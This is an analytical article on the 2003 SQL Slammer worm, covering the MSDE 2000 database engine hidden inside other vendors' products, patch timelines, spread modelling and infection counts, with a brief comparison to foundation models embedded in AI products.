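# The SQL Slammer worm, database engines hidden inside other products, and the comparison with AI models

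## The worm, the database engine and the problem of hidden components

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm that spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running either of two Microsoft database products, SQL Server 2000 and the SQL Server 2000 Desktop Engine (MSDE 2000). Organisations normally installed SQL Server 2000 knowingly and put a database administrator in charge of it. MSDE 2000 was a smaller version that other software makers could build into their own products, so their customers could end up running a Microsoft database engine without having chosen one.

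A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action. IEEE distinguishes it from a virus, which must attach itself to an existing program or file to spread. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number might be considerably higher. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

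Slammer carried no destructive payload, such as code to delete files. CERT/CC (2003), a federally funded centre for internet security at Carnegie Mellon University, found nothing in the worm beyond the search for new machines to infect. Microsoft (2003) reported that the attack had not corrupted customers' data. The worm did harm by overloading networks with traffic from infected machines and by putting database servers out of action.

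### Database engines and background services

A database engine is the program that stores an application's data and answers requests for it, called queries. In *Microsoft Data Engine (MSDE) for Microsoft Visual Studio 6.0*, a guide for programmers on Microsoft's developer site, Fitzgerald (1999) explained that an engine is often just a database management system without its graphical management tools. For example, the programmer of an application that keeps customer records designs the screens, the search box and the printed reports. When a clerk types in a name, the application sends a query to the engine, the engine retrieves the record, and the application displays it. The clerk deals only with the application and has no particular reason to know which company wrote the engine.

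MSDE ran as a service, a background program that the operating system generally starts and stops by itself, whereas people start most programs from a menu. Fitzgerald pointed out that a service needs no windows or buttons because its users are other programs. He was writing about the first MSDE, which Microsoft had built on the older SQL Server 7.0, but Microsoft's editors later added a note that his statements about MSDE also applied to MSDE 2000.

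Kirby (2002), in *Choosing and Using MSDE 2000 as the Database Engine for Your Application*, gave the same description of the newer version three months before the outbreak. MSDE 2000 had no user interface of its own, so a computer could run it with nothing visible on the screen. People used it through the application in which a software maker had embedded it. The only tool that came with it was OSQL, a utility that let an administrator type database commands.

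An embedded component is generally software made by one company that runs inside a product sold by another. The component maker writes the component, the product maker builds it into a product, and the owner runs that product. Microsoft was the component maker for MSDE 2000 and sometimes also the product maker, since it shipped the engine with several of its own products, including its programming suite Visual Studio.

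### How SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 relate

*SQL Server 2000*, a Microsoft product page, states that MSDE 2000 had the same database engine as the other editions of SQL Server 2000 and the same technology for copying data between databases. It differed mainly in capacity. An MSDE database could hold at most 2 gigabytes, while SQL Server could manage terabytes. According to Fitzgerald, MSDE performed as well as SQL Server with up to five simultaneous workloads, but beyond that Microsoft had deliberately slowed it to the level of Jet, the simpler engine inside its Access database program. MSDE also lacked some features, including the more advanced kinds of text search.

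Microsoft had a commercial reason for keeping the two engines compatible. A developer could start with the small engine and move a growing application to the full one without rewriting it. Most applications would run unchanged on either, according to Microsoft's *Upgrading the Redistributable Desktop Engine to SQL Server*. But a fault in the code the engines shared affected both products.

That is what happened with the fault that Slammer used. It was new in the 2000 generation, so SQL Server 7.0 and the first MSDE, which Microsoft also tested, did not have it. Microsoft (2002) published the original security bulletin, MS02-039, on 24 July 2002 and revised it the next day to add that MSDE 2000 was also affected, a small sign of how easily the smaller engine could be overlooked.

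### Ports, packets and the Resolution Service

A computer on a network usually has one address but runs many programs that send and receive data. Each message carries a number, called a port, that the receiving computer uses to pass the message to the right program. A program "listens" on a port when it is ready to accept messages sent to that port. Data crosses the network in packets, small blocks with addressing information at the front.

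Programs mostly send packets using one of two sets of rules, or protocols. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the two computers first exchange messages to set up a connection, and the protocol then provides for reliable delivery in the right order. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) omits all of this, so the sender needs no prior contact with the receiver and no reply from it. *User Datagram Protocol* (Postel, 1980) defines it as a way for programs to send messages with a minimum of machinery and no guarantee that they arrive. A UDP packet has a short header containing the sending port, the receiving port, the length and a checksum for detecting errors, followed by the data.

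SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 both used UDP for the small task of telling programs which port to connect to. Microsoft had made it possible to run several separate copies of the engine, called instances, on one computer. The first instance listened on TCP port 1433. Two instances could not share a port, so each additional one had its own, and a program had to find out which port to use. It sent the instance's name to the SQL Server Resolution Service, which listened on UDP port 1434 and replied with the port number.

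The fault was in this lookup service. Two of its functions copied incoming data into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, without checking that the data would fit. Anyone who could get a specially crafted packet to port 1434 could overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the computer run code they chose. Microsoft rated the fault critical in its July bulletin.

Not every computer with MSDE 2000 was exposed to the worm. CERT/CC added to its advisory on 27 January 2003 that the worm needed a program listening on port 1434, and that SQL Server 2000 always listened there but some applications built on MSDE 2000 did not listen to the network by default. A count of hidden engines would therefore overstate the number open to attack, and an owner who found a copy still had to check whether it was listening.

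### The patches and the outbreak, July 2002 to January 2003

A patch repairs one or a few faults in a program that is already in use. A cumulative patch also contains the repairs from earlier patches. A service pack bundles many repairs and may add tools, drivers and other changes. By the time the worm appeared, Microsoft had offered the repair for the Resolution Service in all three forms.

Microsoft first issued the patch with bulletin MS02-039 on 24 July 2002. The company thanked David Litchfield, of the British firm Next Generation Security Software, for reporting the fault, and advised system administrators to install the patch immediately. Cumulative patches followed on 14 August (MS02-043), 2 October (MS02-056) and 16 October (MS02-061), and the last of these was the latest available when the worm struck. After the outbreak, Microsoft confirmed that each of these patches protected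 against Slammer, although the 16 October patch could interfere with the running of the database until administrators added a further fix.

Service Pack 3 came out on 17 January 2003, according to Microsoft's *How to obtain the latest SQL Server 2000 service pack*. It included the same repair, and owners had eight days to install it before the worm began spreading.

Moore and colleagues estimate that the worm began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January, when it was still Friday evening in the western United States. Microsoft first published the wrong time for its discovery of the attack because it confused time zones, then corrected it to 9:30 p.m. Pacific Time on 24 January, which is 05:30 UTC. CERT/CC issued its advisory on the day of the outbreak. On 26 January Microsoft re-released the October patch with an installer, so administrators no longer had to copy the files into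 place by hand.

*NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice about an infection at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, twice gives the release date of the first patch as 10 July 2002. Microsoft's own bulletin gives 24 July, and Microsoft is the better authority on when its patches were released. The Commission may have confused this patch with another for SQL Server 2000, which Microsoft released on 10 July with bulletin MS02-034. That patch dealt with three other faults, in password encryption, the bulk loading of data and the permissions on a Windows setting. Neither organisation confirms this explanation.

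The two-week discrepancy matters because the patch of 10 July fixed different faults. An attacker could use those faults only with some existing right to run queries or commands on the server, and Microsoft rated them moderate. None of them concerned the Resolution Service, so an administrator who installed that patch and nothing later would, going by Microsoft's list of repairs, have remained open to Slammer.

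### What an owner has to know

Microsoft had publicly offered a fix since 24 July 2002, six months and a day before the outbreak. It addressed the July bulletin to system administrators using SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000. An administrator who knew he had a database server could see that the warning applied to him, but someone who had bought another company's program with MSDE 2000 inside it could read the same warning and think it was meant for other people.

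In the questions and answers attached to MS02-061, Microsoft told owners to check for SQL Server or MSDE by searching the computer for a file named sqlservr.exe. If the file was there, one of the two was installed, and the version number in the file's properties showed whether the machine needed the patch. Owners could do this without knowing anything about databases, but they had to suspect that the file might be there and repeat the search on every computer that might have it, including machines that nobody thought of as database servers.

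The knowledge and control needed for a repair could thus be spread over three organisations. Microsoft knew about the fault, and the product maker knew that its product contained the engine. The owner controlled the computer that needed the patch, but might know neither fact.

Not knowing that a component is present is different from not knowing that a patch for it exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded that the plant computer engineers at Davis-Besse had been unaware of the patch, which does not establish that they were unaware of SQL Server. Popular accounts of Slammer tend to describe the banks, airlines and other organisations it disrupted as victims of software they did not know they had, but that claim needs checking for each organisation.

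Artificial intelligence now has the same arrangement of component maker, product maker and owner. A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which many products are built. A company may sell an assistant for lawyers or for customer service under its own brand but build it on another developer's model. A fault in that model, or a change its developer makes, can affect every product built on it. Customers may not know which model they are using, or that several of their suppliers depend on the same one.

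Database engines and language models differ in obvious ways, and the differences may matter more than the likeness. A copy of MSDE 2000 sat on the owner's own disk, where a search could find it, while many AI products send their requests to a model on somebody else's servers. But both the 2003 worm and today's AI products raise the question of whether owners can protect against a fault in a component they don't know is there.

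## How the database engine came to be inside other companies' products

Microsoft let other companies distribute MSDE 2000 free of charge inside their own products, so it reached people who had never ordered a database. A company whose program kept records could write its own database engine, require customers to supply a database server, or include an engine written by another company.

Vigilante, which sold tools for finding security weaknesses, told CERT/CC that its SecureScan NX shipped with MSDE, while SecureScan SP needed access to a Microsoft SQL Server. A customer could therefore install SecureScan NX, but not SecureScan SP, without thinking about a database. Netwiz, which made a telephone accounting program called MonTel, supplied Jet to small offices and was phasing it out in favour of MSDE.

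Microsoft's licences for several of its other products allowed holders to redistribute MSDE, as Graziano noted in *Appropriate Uses of MSDE* (2002). For example, a programmer with a licence for Visual Studio .NET could build an application around the engine and give every customer a copy of both.

One of Microsoft's licensing conditions increased the number of copies of MSDE. *MSDE licensing rules* (2012), a developer's query about the terms, quotes Microsoft's answer that different vendors could not share a copy. A vendor could use one copy for several of its own applications if it had redistribution rights for each. A computer with products from three companies could therefore end up with three copies of the engine.

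The software allowed several copies of the engine on one computer. Microsoft's *Using SQL Server Desktop Engine Merge Modules* gives a limit of 16 named instances. An owner who found and patched one copy might still have unpatched ones.

### Merge modules

A product maker could put the engine on a customer's computer by having the product's installer run MSDE's own setup program, or by building the engine into the installer with files called merge modules.

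Windows Installer, Microsoft's standard system for setting up software, uses an .msi package that contains a program's files and the instructions for installing them. A merge module is like a simplified package but cannot install anything by itself, according to Microsoft's *merge modules* reference page. The product maker runs a merge tool, which copies everything needed to install the component from the module into the product's own .msi file.

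Microsoft's *HOW TO* article on MSDE setup packages describes the few steps a developer had to take. The developer opened a new setup project in Visual Studio .NET, pointed it to the folder of merge modules on the CD, selected the modules and any others they depended on, and built the package. Commercial tools for building installers automated part of this. Revenera's *Installing MSDE 2000 Merge Modules for Another Language* describes a wizard that put the English modules in the right folder.

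Microsoft listed 19 modules for a minimal installation of the engine. They contained the engine, the agent that ran scheduled jobs, language resources and some general Windows libraries. Four more were optional, and a developer could save space by leaving out the parts for copying data between databases. The installer also had to check which instances were already on the computer, so that the new one got a unique name and the total stayed within 16.

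The customer then ran a single installer for the product, which also installed the engine. An engine installed this way accepted patches only from the product maker, a restriction that became important after the worm.

The engine inside a new product could also be old. Kaseya, which sold software for managing computers remotely, told CERT/CC in March 2003 that its Virtual System Administrator came with MSDE version 8.00.194. A SQL Server 2000 startup log dates that build to 6 August 2000, and InstallSite, a website for developers of installers, gives the same date for most of the MSDE merge modules. Kaseya was distributing an engine almost two years older than the first patch for the Resolution Service, and it told customers to apply Service Pack 3 themselves.

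### Default and optional installation

Some products installed MSDE without asking, and others installed it only if someone chose to include it. This difference affects how plausible it is that an owner didn't know about the engine.

Application Center 2000, Microsoft's software for managing groups of web servers, belonged to the first kind. Microsoft confirmed in *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm* that the product included MSDE 2000 and installed it by default. An administrator who accepted the standard settings could therefore install a database engine without choosing to.

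Visio Enterprise Network Tools, an addition to Microsoft's diagram program, had MSDE 2000 on its CD but did not install it in any default configuration. Microsoft's *Visio Enterprise Network Tools installed with MSDE 2000 may make your computer...* explains that users who wanted automatic network mapping had to run a separate installation first. Project Server 2002 also left the engine out under its default option, according to Microsoft's *Project Server users with MSDE 2000 installed may be vulnerable to the Slammer worm*. If either product had been installed with MSDE, somebody had selected it, but that person might have forgotten or left the organisation.

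News reports in the first days did not always make this distinction. On 26 January Smith (2003) forwarded one, titled *Other Microsoft Programs Said at Risk for Web Worm*, to the Full Disclosure security mailing list. A Microsoft representative named Charney warned in the report that the worm could spread beyond database servers because MSDE was also in Visual Studio .NET and Office XP Developer Edition. Smith asked the list how to tell whether MSDE was installed on a Windows computer. A US government notice, *W32/SQLSlammer* (2003), warned people not to assume that they had MSDE just because they had Access 2000.

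### A local database that listened on the network

Many embedded copies of MSDE stored data for one application on the same computer and did not need a network. Their exposure to the worm depended on whether they still opened UDP port 1434, the port it attacked. Microsoft and CERT/CC gave different answers about whether they did.

Microsoft's *How to help secure network connectivity for SQL Server 2000 local databases* states that versions of SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 before Service Pack 3a, a revision of Service Pack 3, always listened on UDP port 1434, whatever their configuration. This contradicts CERT/CC's statement that some applications built on MSDE 2000 did not listen to the network by default.

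Microsoft is the better authority here because it wrote the engine and its article deals specifically with the port, whereas CERT/CC was revising an advisory during an emergency. The two organisations may also have meant different things. A product maker could switch off the engine's ordinary network connections, which would make the application look purely local while the Resolution Service kept listening, but neither organisation offers this explanation.

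If Microsoft is right, the worm could infect any running copy of MSDE 2000 that lacked the patch and was reachable over the network, even if the product used its database only locally. A firewall could block the worm's packets.

An owner could turn off the engine's network connections with a program called the Server Network Utility. He selected the instance, disabled every protocol, and restarted the engine. Applications on the same computer could still reach the engine through shared memory, an area of memory that two programs can use.

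Turning off the engine's network connections was harder for owners of MSDE than for owners of SQL Server. Some copies of MSDE came without a licence for Microsoft's database tools, so the utility for doing this did not appear in the computer's menus. Owners of those copies had to find and run a file named svrnetcn.exe in one of the engine's folders. Before Service Pack 3a, the procedure closed the ordinary connections but left UDP port 1434 open. In January 2003 an owner therefore had to patch the engine, stop it, or block the port with a firewall.

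Microsoft moved towards safer settings in two steps. Service Pack 3 added an installation switch, DISABLENETWORKPROTOCOLS, that let product makers install a new copy of MSDE with network connections turned off. Connections otherwise stayed on. In Service Pack 3a, new copies had connections turned off unless the product maker enabled them, and a copy without network access no longer listened on port 1434. Upgraded copies kept their existing setting unless the installer specified another. The setup program did not list the switch among its options, so developers had to learn about it from the documentation.

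Owners could check the port without knowing which product had opened it. *SQL Sapphire / SQL-Hell Slammer Worm News* (2003), a page by the software company Gibson Research Corporation, gave a one-line command that showed whether any program on the computer was using port 1434. If the command printed nothing, the worm could not infect the machine at that moment. Like Microsoft's search for the engine's program file, it checked only one computer at a time.

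Microsoft later built a defence into Windows. When a newer version of Windows detected an engine with known faults, it disabled the engine's TCP and UDP ports and recorded a message with instructions for the owner to install a patch or service pack. Microsoft reproduced one such message, dated May 2004. Disabling the ports protected owners who did not know they had the engine, because they did not have to do anything first.

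### Which products contained the engine

Cisco, the maker of network equipment, published one of the most detailed lists for its own products. Cisco (2003) issued its advisory on 26 January and added MSDE 2000 to the text the next day. The final version covers three products:

- CallManager, which handled calls on telephone systems that used computer networks
- Unity, which handled voice messages
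- Building Broadband Service Manager, which managed internet access in buildings such as hotels

Some accounts of Slammer also list Cisco's Intelligent Contact Management, a call-centre system, among the affected products. Cisco initially listed it too, along with Cisco E-mail Manager, but removed both on 27 January because they were not vulnerable. On 3 February it also removed version 5.0 of Building Broadband Service Manager, leaving only version 5.1. Cisco therefore needed more than a week to establish which of its own products were vulnerable.

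Customers got the repairs from Cisco, which had its own version of the October patch for CallManager 3.3. Customers with Building Broadband Service Manager first had to install two other fixes and a version of Java, in a fixed order.

CERT/CC collected statements from a wider group of companies and eventually listed 36 organisations. Eleven were affected, including Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Xerox and the backup software company Veritas, two were not, and the other 23 had supplied no information. By CERT/CC's dates, it notified 33 of the 36 on 13 February or 4 March 2003, weeks after the outbreak. Some product makers had acted earlier on their own. BindView, another security software company, told CERT/CC that it had given customers a tool for finding vulnerable systems about 24 hours after Microsoft announced the fault in July 2002.

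Volunteers filled some of the gaps in the meantime. On 28 January, *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products* (Wysopal, 2003) listed 12 products from companies that Wysopal had not seen issue a warning, including Dell OpenManage, Crystal Reports Enterprise and Veritas Backup Exec. He had gathered the names from mailing lists and a bulletin by the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a US government office. Less than 40 minutes later, *Slapper/Sapphire Vulnerable non-Microsoft products (update)* (Wysopal, 2003) added that Veritas had told its customers on 25 January to install the patch.

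Half of Wysopal's 12 products were tools for security or for controlling internet use. One was McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator, which administrators used to manage antivirus software across a company. Another was Websense Reporter, which reported on employees' use of the web. Laudat (2003), who had both at work, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that they might install MSDE, usually as part of the default installation. He added that Microsoft's list of products with MSDE included only its own, and hoped that Microsoft or someone else would compile a longer one.

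A product could contain MSDE without being vulnerable. In a reply on 5 February, Williams (2003) wrote that the latest version of Websense Reporter contained the older MSDE, based on SQL Server 7.0, which did not have the fault, though he patched it anyway. GRC listed MonTel among applications that might put users at risk, but Netwiz told CERT/CC that a default installation contained only MSDE 1.0 and was not vulnerable, though a customer could also run MonTel on an existing copy of SQL Server 2000.

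Owners could overlook the engine partly because it came inside products that someone looking for database servers would have had little reason to examine. The products on GRC's page include a security system from Chubb, help-desk and sales programs, and Microsoft's computer game *Age of Mythology*.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, warned that some photographic, pharmaceutical and medical equipment contained the vulnerable code. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) reports this warning from a CNN article, without naming models or giving a number of devices. This account supports the claim that medical equipment contained the vulnerable code, but not that the worm infected any of it.

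Panko thought that organisations looking for MSDE would probably not find the copies inside other packages. This overstates the difficulty for owners who searched every disk for the engine's program file, as Microsoft advised, but it is fairer for those who checked a list of purchased software, which would name only the outer products.

### Why the counts differ

No complete register of products containing MSDE existed. The security news service OODA Loop reported that SQLSecurity.com, a website about database security, had listed more than 30 products. Seven months after the outbreak, Berinato (2003) wrote in *Patch and Pray* that Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure had realised that MSDE was in about 130 third-party applications.

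The two figures measure different things. SQLSecurity.com counted products that used either SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000 and published their names, so readers could suggest additions and corrections. Berinato reported a total for MSDE alone and did not name the products or explain how Cooper arrived at the number. An early list could be too short if product makers were slow to disclose what they had shipped. Lists could also include products with the older, unaffected engine, as MonTel and Websense Reporter show.

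The figure of more than 30 is easier to check because the entries behind it were named, but it was probably too low. Cooper's 130 may be closer, although nobody can test it without his list. Chip Andrews, who ran SQLSecurity.com, did not think every entry was an equal threat. He called MSDE "probably a reduced danger" in most cases but insisted that owners had to secure it.

Accounts of another figure from Cooper also differ. Panko, again using CNN, wrote that half of the 4,000 computers on Cooper's corporate network were vulnerable. Berinato wrote that Cooper found MSDE in half of TruSecure's "clients".

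That word could mean the companies that bought TruSecure's services, or it could mean client computers, the ordinary desktop machines that connect to servers. Berinato uses it in the second sense in the following lines, and if he meant that here too, the two accounts may describe the same finding. If he meant customers, his figure is much weaker, because a company would count even if it had MSDE on only one machine. Neither version supports the claim that half of all business computers ran MSDE.

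None of these numbers measures how many of the infected machines ran MSDE. A product could contain the engine and sell very few copies, or sell many to owners whose firewalls blocked the worm. Moore and colleagues' figure of at least 75,000 infected machines covers SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 together. Panko and Berinato both mention infected MSDE copies at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital that had patched its servers, but one hospital isn't enough to estimate the proportion. MSDE certainly contributed to the outbreak, but no source cited so far measured by how much.

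### The empty administrator password

Product makers and owners had a warning about embedded engines before Slammer. CVE Details' *Microsoft » Data Engine*, a page in a public catalogue of software faults, includes an August 2002 entry on copies that had no password for "sa", the system administrator's account, which had full control of the database. The entry covers SQL Server 7.0, SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 1.0, as well as other products that contained them, including Tumbleweed Secure Mail, Compaq Insight Manager and Visio 2000.

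If an engine's administrator password was empty, anyone who could connect to the engine over the network could log in as its administrator. The worms Voyager Alpha Force and Spida got in this way, without exploiting any error in the engine's code. An owner could keep them out by setting a password, but only if he knew the account existed.

MSDE 2000 did not entirely remove the problem. According to Microsoft's *Chapter 10*, a guide to security in SQL Server 2000, the engine could check users by their Windows accounts alone, or it could also accept database accounts such as sa, which Microsoft called Mixed Mode. On Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000, MSDE's setup program chose Windows accounts alone unless the person installing it chose otherwise. Windows 98 and Windows Me did not support that option, so MSDE used Mixed Mode there.

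In Mixed Mode, MSDE's setup program always left the sa password blank. Microsoft had planned two settings for the password, one of them named SAPASSWORD, but the final setup program ignored both, so a product maker who entered a password there would still have installed an engine without one. Somebody had to change the password after the installation, and Microsoft recommended doing so immediately. The setup program for the full SQL Server did ask for a password in Mixed Mode, and although a person could leave it blank, Microsoft advised against it.

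Compaq Insight Manager and Visio 2000 appear both in the catalogue entry and on GRC's Slammer page, so the earlier worms had already drawn attention to database engines inside some of the products that came under suspicion in January 2003. But owners who had responded by setting a strong password were still exposed to Slammer, because it attacked the Resolution Service and did not have to log in.

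## How the worm took over an engine and spread

The worm got into database engines through the Resolution Service, the lookup service on UDP port 1434. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *sql slammer hits web hard* (2003), SQL Server 7.0 was unaffected because the service managed multiple instances on one computer, a feature introduced in SQL Server 2000.

According to Panko, a normal request to the service contained a single byte, which indicated the type of information the program wanted. *SQL Slammer and Other UDP Port 1434 Threats* (Ray, 2003), a paper for a security certification, reproduced the reply from a test machine. The reply contained the names of the computer and the instance, the engine's version and the port. The version was 8.00.194, the August 2000 build that Kaseya was still shipping in its own product in 2003.

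Chip Andrews of SQLSecurity.com had released a tool called SQLPing that sent this one-byte request to a single computer or a whole section of a network. An owner who suspected there were unknown engines on a network could have used the same service to find them before the worm did.

### Why one packet was enough

The service's unchecked buffer was on the stack, where a program keeps short-lived data and a record of where to continue after its current task. A carefully built, over-long request could overwrite that record and make the computer run instructions from the packet.

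CERT/CC's *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 contains stack buffer overflow* (2002) states that the attacker's code would run with the rights of the Windows account the engine used. In the worm's case, CERT/CC identified this as the local SYSTEM account, which has wide control over a Windows computer.

The worm was 376 bytes long. With 28 bytes of headers, it made a 404-byte packet, which both triggered the fault and carried the whole worm. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, was about 4 kilobytes long, and Nimda, another earlier worm, was about 60 kilobytes.

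Panko mistakenly attributed Slammer's small size to a limit of about 400 bytes on the data in a UDP packet. A UDP header's 16-bit length field allows packets more than a hundred times that size. But he was right that such a small program had no room for a destructive payload or for code to hide itself.

Restarting the computer removed the worm, but unless the owner patched the engine before reconnecting the computer, another packet would probably arrive within minutes. At its peak, the worm sent 55 million packets a second across the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, enough for each address to receive one about every 78 seconds on average.

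### Bandwidth and delay

Slammer and Code Red both found computers to infect by random scanning, which means trying internet addresses at random. Most addresses had no vulnerable computer, so how fast a worm spread depended mainly on how quickly it could move on to the next address.

Code Red used TCP, so it had to send a short opening message and wait for an answer before it could send itself. If no computer answered, it waited until a time limit expired. Code Red ran 99 of these attempts in parallel, but most were waiting at any given moment. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, who measured the Slammer outbreak, puts Code Red's speed at about six addresses a second.

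Slammer sent its UDP packet and went straight on to the next address. It did not need a reply, because a single packet was enough to infect a vulnerable engine. The speed of each copy depended on how fast the computer could produce 404-byte packets and its network could carry them. Weaver and colleagues calculated that a copy could send 280 packets a second over a 1-megabit-per-second connection and 28,000 over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

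The highest rate Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000 scans a second. They put the average during the worm's early growth at about 4,000, or roughly 13 megabits per second from each infected machine.

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, their first report on the outbreak, Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Code Red infections had doubled every 37 minutes, about 260 times more slowly, although that worm eventually infected more than 359,000 machines.

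UDP made such a worm easy to write but was not essential. Moore and colleagues warned that a small TCP worm could also send its opening messages at full speed and handle any replies separately, although this would take more programming.

### A model of the spread

A random-scanning worm spreads according to a simple equation that epidemiologists also use for infectious diseases. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines, *a* the share of them that the worm has infected, and *s* the number of packets each infected machine sends per second. Internet addresses at the time had 32 bits, so there were 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses.

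A packet sent to a random address has a chance of *N*/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine. Each infected machine therefore reaches *K* of them per second, where

K = s · N / 2^32

*An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) derives the same rate. As the worm spreads, more of its packets reach machines that it has already infected, and only the share 1 − *a* produces new infections. The infected share then grows at the rate

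da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

At first *a* is close to zero, so growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/*K* seconds. Growth slows as fewer vulnerable machines are left to infect.

With 4,000 packets a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, *K* is about 0.07 per second. The number of infected machines then doubles about every 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. Starting from a single machine, the worm reaches half of the vulnerable population in about 2.7 minutes.

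The agreement is only approximate, partly because the published measurements are slightly inconsistent. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each infected machine initially infected seven others per minute, and treated this as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. At seven infections per minute, one machine takes an average of about 8.6 seconds to infect another, but in the model the number of infected machines would double about every 6 seconds, because new victims start infecting others immediately.

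At 4,000 packets a second, doubling every 6 seconds would require about 125,000 vulnerable machines, and doubling every 8.5 seconds about 88,000. Both figures are compatible with 75,000 being a minimum, but they are too imprecise to replace it because the researchers did not explain how they arrived at the average of 4,000.

The equation also depends on *s* staying constant. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (2010) supports this for each infected machine, because Slammer always sent packets as fast as the computer and network allowed. But the worm soon filled the networks it was using. Weaver and colleagues found that the model matched roughly the first 40 seconds of their data. After that, traffic grew more slowly than the model predicted.

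If all 75,000 machines had kept sending 4,000 packets a second, their combined rate would have been 300 million packets a second. The measured peak, reached after about three minutes, was just over 55 million. The model therefore describes the start of the outbreak well but makes its later stages too fast. In the model, the worm infects 90 percent of vulnerable machines in a little over three minutes, while the researchers reported only that this happened within ten.

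### What hidden copies mean for defence

The model can show what might have happened if owners had patched every database server they knew about and missed the engines inside other products. This example assumes that these hidden engines made up a fifth of the 75,000 machines, because nobody published a reliable count.

With 15,000 vulnerable machines left, the worm's packets would have found a victim only a fifth as often. The number of infected machines would have doubled about every 50 seconds, and the worm would have needed about 11.5 minutes to infect half of the 15,000. The table gives the results for other shares, again with 4,000 packets a second and one infected machine at the start.

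| Share of machines left unpatched | Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75,000 | 10 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| Half | 37,500 | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| One in five | 15,000 | 50 seconds | 11.5 minutes |
| One in twenty | 3,750 | 3.3 minutes | 39 minutes |
| One in a hundred | 750 | 16.5 minutes | 2.6 hours |

Patching would have protected each patched machine, but it would have given the owners of unpatched machines little extra time. Moore and colleagues found that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, though in their slides they put the start of a substantial response at two to three hours. On these figures, owners would have had to patch well over 95 percent of the vulnerable machines for people to have been able to intervene reliably.

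Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to write scanning worms for programs with 20,000 or fewer copies on the internet, because a random packet would rarely find one. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

The result depends heavily on how fast the hidden engines could send packets. Many were on desktop computers, some of which may have had slow connections. If the 15,000 machines had averaged only 280 packets a second, the rate for a 1-megabit connection, the worm would have taken about 2.7 hours to reach half of them. Network operators might then have stopped much of the spread. But an office computer with a fast connection could send as much traffic as a server.

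Patching four machines in five might not have reduced the congestion much either. If each of the remaining 15,000 machines sent 4,000 packets a second, together they would send 60 million a second, slightly more than the peak measured in the real outbreak. Bottlenecks near the infected machines would have held back some of this traffic, but the traffic also did the most harm at those bottlenecks.

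The true share of hidden engines may have been much larger than a fifth. In *SQL slammer analysed*, a short post on his weblog, Willison (2003) reported that Robert Graham, then chief technology officer of the security company ISS, had analysed the worm and attributed most infections to embedded MSDE. Willison gave no figures.

Ray also wrote that the worm infected more machines running MSDE than SQL Server, but his evidence was the number of products that contained the engine, not the number of infected machines. He credited Graham's paper and their discussions as his motivation, so his claim is probably not independent of Graham's. Together, the claims make it plausible that MSDE accounted for most infections, but they do not establish it.

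### Counting the infected machines

Moore and colleagues used network telescopes, which are ranges of mostly unused internet addresses where researchers record whatever arrives. Few people have reason to contact an unused address, so a packet arriving there with the worm's size and port almost certainly comes from an infected machine. The telescopes covered the equivalent of one in every 16,384 addresses, or about 262,000. The researchers multiplied the worm traffic they received by 16,384 to estimate the total for the whole internet.

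In the first 30 minutes, researchers recorded packets from 74,856 different addresses. About 43 percent were in the United States and 12 percent in South Korea. They treated the total as a minimum because the worm's random-number generator, which picked the next address to try, had errors.

The generator calculated each address from the one before. The worm's author made mistakes, so each copy cycled through a list much shorter than the full range of addresses. Two bits of the address never changed in any given copy, so no copy could reach more than a quarter of the internet. Copies started at different points, based on how long each computer had been running. Together they covered the whole address space, so the mistakes did little to slow the worm.

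The flaws in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from the researchers, because a copy whose list contained none of the monitored addresses never sent them a packet. With a working generator, even a machine sending 280 packets a second would have sent about 30 to the telescopes in half an hour, and the count would have missed very few machines.

Counting addresses could also miss infected desktop computers. An office network can put many computers behind one internet address, so several infected machines running MSDE might be counted as one. Moore and colleagues did not estimate how often this happened.

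Other counts from the time are less useful. Self (2003), in a mailing list message titled *A look at the MS-SQL worm*, reported that Dartmouth College had seen 10,000 sources in the first 30 minutes and 16,000 at the peak, but those figures cover only what one institution saw. eWeek's *Slammer Source Code Provides Clues* cited one expert's figure of more than 50,000 machines in the first hour and unnamed experts' later total of more than 200,000. The larger total could be right if the worm kept infecting more machines over the weekend, but Moore and colleagues explained how they got their count.

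### Did the worm forge its return address?

Panko wrote that Slammer put a random, false source address on its packets to make infected machines harder to find. If he was right, the count of 74,856 addresses would not show how many machines were infected, because the addresses would not belong to the machines that sent the packets.

The count is strong evidence against him. At the peak rate, the telescopes would have received about 6 million packets in 30 minutes. If each had carried an address picked at random from 4.3 billion, almost all the addresses would have been different, and the researchers would have recorded millions of them. Even at a tenth of the peak rate, they would have seen about 600,000.

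The worm's code also suggests that it did not forge the sender's address on its packets. Weaver and colleagues show that it sent them with an ordinary Windows function, which normally fills in the computer's real address. To forge the address, a program has to build more of the packet itself.

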